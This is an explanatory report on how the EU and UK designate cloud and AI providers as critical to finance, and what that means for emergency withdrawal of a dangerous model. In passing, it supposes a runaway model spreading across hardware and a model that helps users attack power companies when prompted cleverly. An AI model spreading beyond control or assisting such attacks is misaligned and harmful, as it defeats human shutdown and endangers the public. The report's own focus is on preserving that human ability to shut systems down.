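# Designating AI and cloud providers as critical infrastructure, and what it does to emergency withdrawal

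## What it means to call a provider critical, and to withdraw an AI system

Critical infrastructure is a legal category for systems that a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply and payment networks. The EU and the UK have recently passed laws that extend the idea to the technology companies that banks rely on, and there is a dispute in the United States about extending it to AI. Designation is when a public authority formally names a provider, an asset or a whole sector as critical, with legal consequences.

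Infrastructure is usually called critical because of what would happen if it stopped working. American law covers systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) includes this wording in its request, on behalf of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure. Under EU law, the test is whether an asset is necessary for providing an essential service. Neither test depends on whether the asset is safe. A dam can be indispensable and badly cracked, and thousands of organisations may likewise depend on an AI model in the week someone finds that it is dangerous.

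AI law also uses the word "critical", but for infrastructure that an AI system might disrupt. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident", reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes any AI malfunction that causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A designated AI provider would be both a possible source of such an incident and part of the infrastructure that one could disrupt.

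### The layers of an AI service

An AI service consists of several layers, often supplied by different firms. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, count five: specialised chips; infrastructure, meaning data centres and cloud services; data and data tools; foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that others can adapt to many tasks; and the applications that people use. Cutting off new chips or training data slows the development of the next model but leaves the current one running. To interrupt a live service, somebody has to act at the data centre, cloud platform, model or application.

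The data centre is the building, with its power, cooling and racks of chips. The cloud platform is the software through which customers rent a share of it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the platform supplies processing power, storage for training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), activity logs, and the controls that decide who may use what. The environments that load a model and the gateways that take in users' requests run on top of these. A hosted model needs most of this to answer a question, and much software unrelated to AI also needs most of it to work.

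Some firms work in only one of the five layers, while others work in nearly all of them. Frost and colleagues find that the large listed American AI firms each operated in about two layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three to four. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet work in most or all of the layers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model developers, sell little computing or cloud capacity to outsiders. A designation that names a company without specifying which services it covers could therefore apply to a chatbot as well as to data centres.

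The same model also reaches customers by several routes. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced two ways to reach it inside Amazon's cloud alone: Bedrock, which Amazon runs, and a separate platform that Anthropic runs. Microsoft offered it through its own cloud service, Foundry, and also inside GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers whose users need never deal with Anthropic at all. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's schedule for retiring old models, shows how control over the cloud routes and Anthropic's own divides:

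| Route to a Claude model | Who operates it | Who sets the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, Anthropic's own interface for developers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |

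An old model can thus disappear from Anthropic's own interface and go on answering requests through Bedrock.

Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to summarise loan files. If Anthropic withdraws that model, the bank keeps its stored files, logins and logs, and can switch the application to another Bedrock model after some testing. If Anthropic becomes unavailable, the bank loses every Claude model and has to use another developer's, but it can stay on Amazon. If the bank loses Amazon's cloud, it also loses its files, its logins and anything else it ran there, though Google and Microsoft still offer Claude. Removing a model, removing its developer and removing a cloud are three different operations, and losing the cloud affects the customer by far the most. The difference between the first two was visible in June 2026. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds,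 Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes Microsoft making Claude generally available to its cloud customers while a dispute with the US government held up Anthropic's two newest models.

### Four effects of the word "critical"

Laws that call something critical can do four quite different things to it.

In its mildest form, calling a provider critical means that the state protects it and gives it priority when it needs help. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), designation in the United States brings help with responding to incidents and keeping operations going, security software, and up-to-date intelligence about threats, often free of charge. Power companies already get this kind of attention. In April 2026, S&P Global reports, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned utilities that Iranian affiliates might try to exploit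 their control systems. Protection and help of this kind are mostly what ARI wants for AI. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists were still pressing for a designation in November 2026, and treats the exchange of information with federal law enforcement as a danger to the industry's critics.

Under supervision, the provider answers to an authority that can ask for information, carry out inspections and demand improvements. The National Bank of Belgium, for example, leads the central banks that oversee SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The EU and UK regimes for technology suppliers to the financial sector mainly take this form.

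A duty to continue requires a provider to keep serving its customers unless it gets permission to stop. An American railway, for example, needs authorisation from a federal body, the Surface Transportation Board, before it can abandon a line.

State control goes furthest, because the government can tell the provider what to do or put someone else in charge. In April 2022, for example, Germany's economy ministry placed Gazprom Germania, a Russian-owned gas company, under the trusteeship of the federal network regulator to secure the gas supply.

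A single law can mix these effects, for example by combining protection with a little supervision. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to work out a national cyber strategy, proposed what PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* calls a "bargain". Operators of critical infrastructure would get some liability protection and access to government resources, and in return would report cyber incidents to CISA. Two countries can both call a cloud company critical and mean almost unrelated things by it, so a report that AI "has become critical infrastructure" somewhere is very little evidence of whether anyone there could switch it off.

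### Emergency withdrawal

Emergency withdrawal means taking an AI system, or a provider's service, out of use within minutes to weeks because someone judges it dangerous. It includes both "withdrawal" and "recall" as the EU's AI Act defines them. Withdrawal covers measures to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall covers getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use among organisations that already have it. Amendments in 2026 added new definitions but kept both of these, as the updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Recall is the harder part of emergency withdrawal because people already depend on the system by then.

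Four questions pin down any particular case: who acts, what they withdraw, how fast, and for what reason.

A provider, a customer, a regulator or a government may withdraw an AI system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes an AI company revoking access to a model that is causing an emergency, and a compute provider cutting off the hardware that a runaway model would need to spread. Often one party decides on a withdrawal and another carries it out, as when a regulator orders a bank to stop using a model. Sometimes nobody can withdraw a system. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or loses them to a thief, cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. For models that stay on rented hardware, the same document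 suggests that a developer could prepare by keeping its large training runs in one or a few known data centres, with a direct line to the cloud operator, who could then physically shut the machines down on request.

A provider can withdraw anything from a single function to a whole platform. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls available once a model is in use, sets out four steps that a platform should have ready: limiting the rate at which users can call a model, suspending one customer, retiring one version, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found four vendors that offer part of this. Disabling a single function, such as a model's ability to run code on its own, is probably one of the smaller steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose policy runs from rolling a model back to an earlier version up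 to "full market removal or deletion" as a last resort. It criticizes the policy for giving too little detail on what would trigger the last resort. Withdrawal differs from deletion in that a provider can restore a withdrawn model if somebody has kept the weights.

How quickly a provider withdraws a model depends heavily on the reason. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Emergency withdrawal falls under that exception. For models launched on Bedrock since September 2026, Amazon's terms in AWS's *Model lifecycle* give customers either six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model. The page mentions a safety exception for only one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own terms. Amazon's contracts may well give it other grounds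 for acting faster, but a customer who reads only the published schedule would plan for months of notice.

A withdrawal counts as an emergency only if whoever withdraws the system does it because they judge it dangerous, even if they are wrong or the provider disputes it. An outage looks identical to the customer, but nobody decides on it. A company can prepare for an outage by keeping a second copy of its service running elsewhere, perhaps the same model in another data centre or on another cloud. That copy is no use if the model itself is the danger, so the company then needs a different model or people who can do the job by hand.

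### Three cases

Retiring an old model is a non-emergency withdrawal. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 30 November it did. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's general reason for retiring models is to free capacity for newer ones. The case shows that Anthropic can remove a model and does so routinely, but customers had 61 days' notice and a recommended replacement.

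Even routine retirements meet resistance. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). It had removed the model once before, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred it. Hospitals and banks could presumably press a developer much harder than those users did.

When a bank changes its cloud supplier, the customer makes the withdrawal. It stops using the whole provider, but other customers keep their service. The bank has to rebuild storage, access controls and logging elsewhere and move its applications across, which banks plan over months or years. It might move because of price or worry about depending on one firm, and neither reason makes this an emergency withdrawal under the definition. But if the bank had to leave because the provider had become dangerous, it would have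 to do the same work in a few weeks. How much it could do in that time would depend on substitutability, meaning how easily, how fast and at what cost it can replace the service, and on whether it has an exit plan, a prepared way of moving the work to another supplier, in-house or to manual processing.

A government order to shut off a model overnight because it is judged dangerous meets every part of the definition of emergency withdrawal, since a public authority makes the decision, the provider carries it out, it applies to one model, and the reason is danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts the closest real case, the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 after a US order that took effect immediately. The order was an export control aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not check nationality in real time.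 A measure can therefore work as an emergency withdrawal without formally being one, as long as it takes the system out of use.

Neither the routine retirement nor the overnight order required the provider to be designated critical. Designation would add four legal effects to cases like these. Protection is meant to keep a provider running, but the channels it opens between companies and government could also help warnings arrive sooner. Supervision might give an authority a record of who depends on which model, which it would want before withdrawing one. A duty to continue service would require the provider to get permission before switching off a model found to be dangerous, unless the law made an exception. A government with control over a provider can order it to withdraw a dangerous model or to keep the model running. Whether each effect would help or obstruct emergency withdrawal is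 open to argument and depends on what the law in each place provides.

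## How the EU and the UK decide which providers are critical

The EU and UK laws on critical technology suppliers cover only companies that serve the financial sector. Banks, insurers and exchanges rent much of their computing from a few large firms outside finance, so trouble at one of those firms can affect many institutions at once. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) traces the UK regime to 2021, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw them more directly.

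### The EU's criteria and thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage the risks of their information and communication technology (ICT) since January 2025. Article 31 lets the EU's three financial supervisors, known as the ESAs, jointly designate a supplier as a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP). The ESAs are the European Banking Authority, the markets authority ESMA, and the insurance and pensions authority EIOPA.

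The ESAs have to weigh four things, which Springlex's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), an unofficial online copy of the law, sets out:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given how many firms it serves and how large they are;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- whether they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
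- how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

If the supplier belongs to a corporate group, the ESAs assess the services of the whole group together.

These criteria leave a lot of room for argument, so the European Commission set numerical thresholds for them in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). A supplier must meet every threshold in the first step of the assessment before the ESAs examine it in depth in the second.

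To meet the threshold for systemic impact, a supplier must serve at least 10% of the firms in at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. Only services that support critical or important functions count. A supplier that serves just the three largest banks in Europe might cover a third of all bank assets and still miss the threshold, because three banks are a tiny fraction of the number of banks.

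The regulation judges the importance of a supplier's customers using lists that banking supervisors already keep. The supplier must serve one global systemically important institution (a bank so large that its collapse would hurt the world economy), three institutions that matter at national or EU level, or one such institution with an importance score above 3,000. Under a separate threshold for customers other than these banks, it must also serve one clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository that national authorities regard as systemic, or three other systemic firms. Read literally, the regulation requires suppliers to pass both thresholds, so a company used by every big bank but by no other kind of systemic firm would not qualify.

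A supplier meets the substitutability criterion if at least 10% of the firms in a category have no other supplier with enough capacity to do the same job, or if at least 10% would find it highly difficult to move. The 10% is a share of all firms in the category, not just the supplier's customers. A supplier that serves 9% of banks therefore cannot meet either threshold for banks, even if none of those banks could switch.

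Reliance for critical functions has no separate threshold because the other counts already include only services that support those functions. The ESAs consider it at step two, where they use judgement. They assess how badly customers would be affected if the service stopped, whether suppliers rely on the same subcontractors, how far the important customers depend on one another, whether the service is critical to their work, and whether any real alternative exists.

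The EU designates a provider as a CTPP only if a sizeable part of some category of firms could not easily switch to another provider. The designated companies are therefore the ones that customers would have most trouble dropping within weeks in an emergency withdrawal.

### From the registers to the list

Under DORA, every financial firm keeps a register of information on its contracts with ICT suppliers. National authorities send these data once a year to the Oversight Forum, which advises the ESAs on designations, and the ESAs can add other information they hold. Designations therefore depend heavily on how each bank fills in its register. If a bank decides that an AI model for summarising loan files does not support a critical or important function, that use is not counted.

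The data can also be old. The ESAs must use the most recent figures they have during the assessment year, but the regulation allows them to use figures received by 31 December of the previous year. An AI developer that wins most of its bank customers in spring may not show up until the following year's assessment.

When the ESAs conclude that a supplier is critical, the Lead Overseer notifies it. The Lead Overseer is the ESA responsible for the customers that hold the largest share of assets. After being notified, the supplier has six weeks to dispute the finding in a reasoned statement, and the Lead Overseer may ask for more information within 30 days. Once the ESAs confirm the designation, oversight begins within a month, and the supplier must tell its financial customers that it is now critical. The ESAs publish the list of critical suppliers and must update it every year.

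The EU exempts financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own corporate group, and companies that work in a single member state for purely domestic customers. It also exempts suppliers already overseen by the EU's central banks, a group that seems to include the payment network SWIFT.

A supplier that the ESAs leave off the list can apply to join it, and the ESAs have six months to decide. A supplier might apply because one overseer could be easier to deal with than hundreds of worried customers. If a designated company is based outside the EU, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. An American AI developer that was designated and declined to do so would lose its EU financial customers, whether or not its systems were dangerous.

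### The UK's single question

Section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which Parliament added in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" (CTP) if, in the Treasury's opinion, a failure in or disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury may consider the company's services individually or together. The section sets no percentage thresholds, but the Treasury must consider how material the services are to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many financial firms use them and of what type.

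The UK's statutory factors do not include substitutability. The Treasury can still consider it, because a supplier that all its customers can replace within hours poses little threat to the financial system. But a company can be critical even if all its customers could move elsewhere within a month, if the disruption during that month would do enough damage.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers are critical, though most of the expertise lies with three regulators: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Treasury must consult them and generally waits for their recommendation, but it can act without one, according to the Bank's page on the regime, *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. It must also notify the company in writing and consider its reply. Treasury guidance allows about six months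 from recommendation to decision, of which the company usually has three to reply. The Treasury then designates the company through regulations that neither House of Parliament debates or approves.

The regulations name a legal entity, and a separate letter lists which of the company's services the Treasury considers material. The regulators review those services periodically, and the set may change. In principle, a cloud company's service for hosting AI models could therefore become material after designation without new regulations. The same guidance allows for removing a company from the list, normally when the regulators recommend it.

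Both procedures take months, so when a regulator discovers that a model is dangerous, it can immediately use any powers that designation brings only if the developer has already been designated.

### Who is on the lists

The ESAs published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names, and they go well beyond cloud computing:

| Kind of supplier | Designated in the EU |
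|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and systems | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The grouping is approximate because several of these firms do more than one thing. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, notes in *DORA* that some suppliers missing from the list arguably meet the criteria too, and points to internet outages on the day the list came out. A second list is due around the end of 2026.

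The Treasury started with fewer providers than the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers* (2026) dates the regulations to 8 July 2026. They took effect on 13 July, and FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the four entities as Microsoft's Irish operating company, Oracle's British one, and the companies that Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud use for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The EU list includes the same Amazon, Google and Microsoft entities, so EU and UK regulators both oversee those three subsidiaries.

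Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported on 17 November that these five brought the total to nine designated firms. BlackRock is an asset manager, and the Treasury presumably designated it because of Aladdin, the risk-management software it sells to other institutions. The government publishes each designation on legislation.gov.uk.

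No stand-alone AI developer is among the EU's 19 designated providers or the UK's first four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the leading French developer, are all absent. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM build their own AI models, and the first three also host other companies' models, but they are listed because banks run on their infrastructure.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had asked for more in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), one of its three recommendations was that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers as CTPs. The regime had existed for a year without any designations, and Computer Weekly quoted the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". In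 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to decide on its first designations by the end of the year, and it did so more than five months early.

The July designations met the cloud part of the recommendation. Hillier welcomed them and said there "may come a time" when the government has to consider designating specific AI firms, which is much softer than "must". The Treasury told the committee that it intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. It also wrote that designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a company's services, so a developer's absence from the list does not show whether the Treasury considers its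 models safe.

There is a decent argument for designating model providers sooner. The Mills Review, an independent study that the FCA commissioned, expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030, and sees concentration among model providers as a growing source of risk. From 18 March 2027, new rules will also require British financial firms to report operational incidents and their use of third parties, and HSF Kramer expects the reports to help regulators identify candidates for designation. The main argument for waiting is that banks can still swap models more easily than clouds. How long that will remain true is hard to say and probably depends on how deeply banks build particular models into their systems.

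EU supervisors are also reaching AI developers indirectly, through the banks and insurers they supply. On 31 July 2026 the ESAs issued a statement on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on the developers. It sets out what banks and insurers should expect of their suppliers, and DORA already requires their contracts to cover matters such as audits, subcontracting and termination rights. A developer that no regulator oversees may therefore still face demands from its customers that began with a regulator.

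### A worked example

In this invented example, the EU has 1,000 banks, and 300 of them use a model from the AI developer Modelco for critical functions. Sixty buy it directly from Modelco, and 240 buy it through a cloud platform: 120 through Cloud A, 80 through Cloud B and 40 through Cloud C. The table compares Modelco and Cloud A with the step-one thresholds.

| Step-one test | Threshold | Modelco, direct sales only | Modelco, clouds included | Cloud A |
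|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks served | 10% | 6% | 30% | 45% |
| Share of bank assets those banks hold | 10% | 14% | 50% | 70% |
| Global systemically important banks served | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Systemic clearing houses served | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all banks that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% | 3% | 7% | 30% |

Cloud A passes every test. Modelco fails three if the ESAs count only its direct customers, and one if they also count the banks it reaches through cloud providers.

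A lot depends on whether indirect customers count, and the rules are not entirely clear about it. Article 31 expressly covers reliance through subcontractors, and under a recital to the Commission's regulation (an introductory paragraph explaining its purpose), the ESAs should assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. However, the formulas for the 10% shares refer simply to firms that receive services from "the same" supplier and do not mention subcontracting. The ESAs could probably read the formulas broadly, given the recital, but they would also need the data, and a register that shows only "Cloud A" as the supplier of an AI service would hide Modelco. If Modelco applied for designation itself, the rules for applicants in Springlex (2025) would require it to list any CTPPs that rely on it, where that information is available, so the lawmakers evidently foresaw suppliers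 that reach customers through other suppliers.

Even on the broad count, Modelco does not meet the substitutability threshold. Of the 300 banks that use its model, only 70 would have serious trouble replacing it, because the rest could switch to a rival model on the same cloud after some testing. Suppose that over the next year more banks adapt the model to their own data and rebuild their fraud screening around it, and the number that would struggle to switch rises to 110, or 11% of all banks. Modelco then meets the step-one thresholds, and the ESAs have to examine it properly. That examination would begin only after many of its customers had become dependent on the model.

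Until then, the ESAs oversee the three clouds, provided the other two also pass. If they look at each cloud separately, they find 120, 80 and 40 banks using the model, but they miss that all these banks depend on a single model that would be dangerous on all three platforms at once. They also miss the 60 direct customers, who do not appear under any cloud. The registers may contain the data the ESAs need to work out the total, but the thresholds do not require them to do so.

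In the UK, the Treasury could designate Modelco without these calculations. Modelco sells directly to banks, so it falls within section 312L. A developer that sold only through clouds might not, because the section covers companies that provide services "to" financial firms. The Treasury would have to judge what would happen if the model failed. Most of the banks could replace it in a few weeks, which counts against designation. But if 300 banks lost their fraud screening on the same morning, a few weeks could be long enough to damage confidence in the financial system. The Treasury could designate Modelco on that ground even though it would not meet the EU's thresholds.

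## Whether supervision and exit plans make a provider removable

The EU and UK tend to designate the suppliers that customers would find hardest to drop. People who favour designation can reply that it sets in motion work that makes those suppliers easier to drop. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Supervisors collect data on which financial firms depend on which provider, and for what.
2. Those firms must plan how they would leave.
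3. The provider must help them leave.
4. An authority that judges a provider or an AI model dangerous can therefore tell firms to stop using it, and they can obey without payments or lending breaking down.

EU law already requires the data, the exit plans and the provider's help, and UK law requires much the same in a different form. The claim that these make a provider removable is a prediction. It depends on the data being good, the plans working within days, and the provider's help being useful when the provider is itself the problem.

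Designation is only partly responsible for this. DORA's rules on registers, contracts and exit plans apply to every technology supplier of an EU financial firm, whether or not the supplier is designated as critical. An EU bank that buys a model directly from Anthropic, which neither the EU nor the UK designated in their first rounds, must already record the contract and, if the model supports a critical or important function, plan how to leave. In the EU, designation adds an overseer for the provider. It adds more in the UK, where only critical third parties must prepare for the end of their service.

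### What supervisors know about who depends on whom

Under Article 28 of DORA (available on EUR-Lex), a supervisor can ask to see a financial firm's full register of technology contracts. The firm must also tell the supervisor in good time when it plans a contract for a critical function, or when a function becomes critical. The duty to report that a function has become critical matters for AI, because a tool that a bank bought to help staff write emails can later be used in its lending decisions.

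The ESAs held a trial collection of registers in 2024, and the consultancy EY has published some of the results. Firms reported more than 18,000 functions and over 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 providers. Only 6.5% of the submissions passed every data check, but half of the others failed no more than five of the 116 checks, and most firms had not yet tried to file a complete register. Even a small error can hide a shared dependency, though. If three banks enter the same cloud company under three different codes, a computer adding up the entries will count three small dependencies instead of one large one.

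The quality of the data was still a problem two years later. For the 2026 collection, the European Banking Authority added a review of the content, and firms might have to file again after it. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives two examples of entries the review would catch, a dummy code for the provider's parent company and "not applicable" as the provider's name, but these don't show how common such entries are. In Luxembourg, only about 40% of firms had filed by 16 March, two weeks before the deadline, according to EY's *DORA register of information quality checks do not stop at submission*, though this may show only that firms file close to the deadline.

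Even a perfect register lags behind events. The registers that firms filed in March 2026 described their contracts as of 31 December 2025. A bank can also switch models under the same cloud contract, so the register may not show which model it is currently using. The standard template has a field for whether an exit plan exists, so supervisors can count the plans, but they would have to read them to judge their quality.

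The UK also collects information from providers. Under a supervisory statement that the Bank of England (2024) issued jointly with the PRA and the FCA, a critical third party must map the people, suppliers and technology behind each of its systemic services within 12 months of designation. The statement lists AI models among its examples of what to map. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the first four companies the Treasury designated, have until July 2027 to finish.

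In the first hours of an emergency, the best record of who depends on a model is probably the developer's or cloud operator's log of who has been calling it. Regulators could ask for that log, and designation makes it more likely that they know whom to ask. A UK critical third party must name a central point of contact whom regulators can reach outside business hours during an incident, and this requirement may help an emergency withdrawal more than the registers do.

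### What an overseer can make a provider do

In the EU, the Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate, and inspect a designated provider's premises. It normally gives notice of an inspection but can skip this in an emergency. Its staff may seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires, to preserve evidence rather than to shut down a data centre. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country's authorities do not object. These conditions would matter a lot for AI because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

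Article 33 is the part of DORA that best supports the case for designation. It requires the Lead Overseer to assess, among other things, whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, so that they can effectively use their right to terminate. If the overseer finds that a cloud provider's customers cannot readily move, it can recommend changes to the provider's technology or contract terms. Individual banks rarely have the bargaining power to get such changes themselves. According to DORA's recitals, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), financial firms often struggle to negotiate terms that suit their regulatory duties.

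The provider can refuse a recommendation. Before issuing one, the Lead Overseer must give the provider 30 days to show how the change would affect customers outside finance. Once the recommendation is issued, the provider has 60 days to accept it or explain why it will not. If the provider fails to answer, or its explanation is poor, the Lead Overseer names it publicly.

The daily penalties do not fill this gap. The Lead Overseer can fine a provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, every day for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The fines only enforce requests for information, inspections, and reports on what the provider has done about recommendations. They can therefore make a cloud company describe how its customers would leave without making it improve the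 process. Pressure through customers is stronger, because national supervisors must tell banks about the risks the Lead Overseer finds, and banks must take them into account. A supervisor can force a bank to suspend a service only as a last resort.

Designation also means that national authorities need the Lead Overseer's agreement to take measures concerning a provider once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual oversight plan for that provider. This stops the authorities of 27 countries from making conflicting demands, which is sensible in normal times, but it adds a step for a national supervisor who wants to act against a dangerous service overnight.

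### Exit plans and the right to leave

Article 28 requires an EU financial firm to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house. It must document a comprehensive plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. If a bank really met this standard for an AI model, most of the case for designation would follow, because the bank could stop using the model whenever a supervisor told it to.

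The contract must also let the firm terminate in certain circumstances, including a significant breach of the law or the contract by the provider, evidence of weaknesses in how the provider manages technology risk, and any change that could alter how well the service performs. None clearly covers an AI model that is dangerous to others but works well for the bank. Suppose a developer finds that its model will help any user break into power companies if asked in the right way, but the model still summarizes the bank's loans as well as before. The bank might argue that the discovery reveals weak risk management at the developer, or it might have broader termination rights in its contract, but DORA does not clearly guarantee it a right to terminate because a model endangers the public.

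A bank can stop sending requests to a model immediately, without first ending the contract, and dispute the fees later. Its dependence on the work the model does keeps it from stopping, and no termination clause can remove that dependence.

DORA's rule on transition periods is poorly suited to emergency withdrawal. It requires contracts for critical functions to set an adequate period during which the provider keeps serving a departing customer. A bank that leaves over price needs this time, but one that leaves because the model is dangerous needs the service to stop quickly. If the developer itself wants to pull the model, a customer might even cite the clause to demand that the service continue. A well-drafted contract would make an exception for safety.

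The UK's rule covers an abrupt end to a service more plainly. Under the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, a critical third party must have measures for the termination of any systemic service "for any reason". These must include arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way, transfer it to someone else where applicable, and return customers' assets. The Bank of England lists insolvency, supervisory or enforcement action, and an incident from which the provider cannot recover among the possible reasons. The provider must share its termination plans with customers to help them make their own, and give them reasonable support for a suitable period afterwards.

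That support has a limit that matters particularly for AI, because the provider need not hand over its intellectual property beyond what an orderly termination requires. A bank that leaves can take its documents, its instructions to the model and its records of past answers, but probably not the model, even a version that the developer adapted to the bank's data. Much of what a bank gains by adapting a model stays with the developer, whereas a database company's customers can usually load their data into a rival's database and carry on.

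It is hard to judge from outside whether exit plans work, because banks do not publish the results of their tests. Copla, which sells advice on DORA compliance and so has a commercial interest, argues in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* that many institutions think a termination right and a notice period are enough, and learn otherwise only when someone tests the plan on a critical function. British regulators ask firms to prepare especially for a "stressed exit", meaning a departure forced by a provider's failure. An emergency withdrawal is a stressed exit in which the service may still be working normally when the customer has to leave.

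Data on incidents are more plentiful. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About a third crossed borders, and the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited. FOW (2026) reports that nearly 29% involved technology providers, infrastructure operators or other outside parties. These figures suggest that financial firms cope fairly well with ordinary failures, including those of their suppliers. They do not show that firms could manage without a supplier, because suppliers usually restore service after an ordinary failure.

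### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 was the nearest thing to a public test. It came nine months after DORA took effect, but before either the EU or the UK had designated Amazon. By Amazon's account, two automated processes in its Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and left an empty entry in the directory that computers use to find DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. Engineers had DynamoDB working again in about three hours, but because of the knock-on effects, Amazon needed about 15 hours to restore everything.

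The trouble reached Britain, where customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland reported problems with their banking services. Amazon warned at the time that some worldwide functions that depend on Virginia, such as changes to access permissions, might also be failing. A bank's register could correctly list London as the place where Amazon processes its data and still omit this kind of dependence. Mapping by the provider, as the UK now requires, is a better way to find it.

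The outage also undermined many firms' plan to start new machines when old ones fail, because for much of that day customers had difficulty starting new virtual machines in the region. Firms that already had a second copy running in another region were better placed. The Bank of England's statement covers this problem only for the provider's own backup. When a critical third party sets the longest disruption it would tolerate, it should consider whether its backup site could handle a sudden rush of demand.

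The outage is weaker evidence about exit plans than it looks, because firms had no reason to start a migration lasting weeks when Amazon was likely to be back by evening. Waiting was usually the right choice, but it would not be an option in an emergency withdrawal. Still, many organisations had no quick substitute when they lost one supplier for a few hours, and they would need one on the first day of a withdrawal. Amazon engineers also spent the day trying to restore the service, whereas in a withdrawal the people who know the system best might be working to keep it off.

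### Moving to another cloud under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers since 12 September 2025. The right covers most cloud services, whether or not they are designated as critical. According to DLA Piper (2025), customers can terminate regardless of what the contract says, even if they signed it before that date and agreed to a minimum term. The provider can require at most two months' notice.

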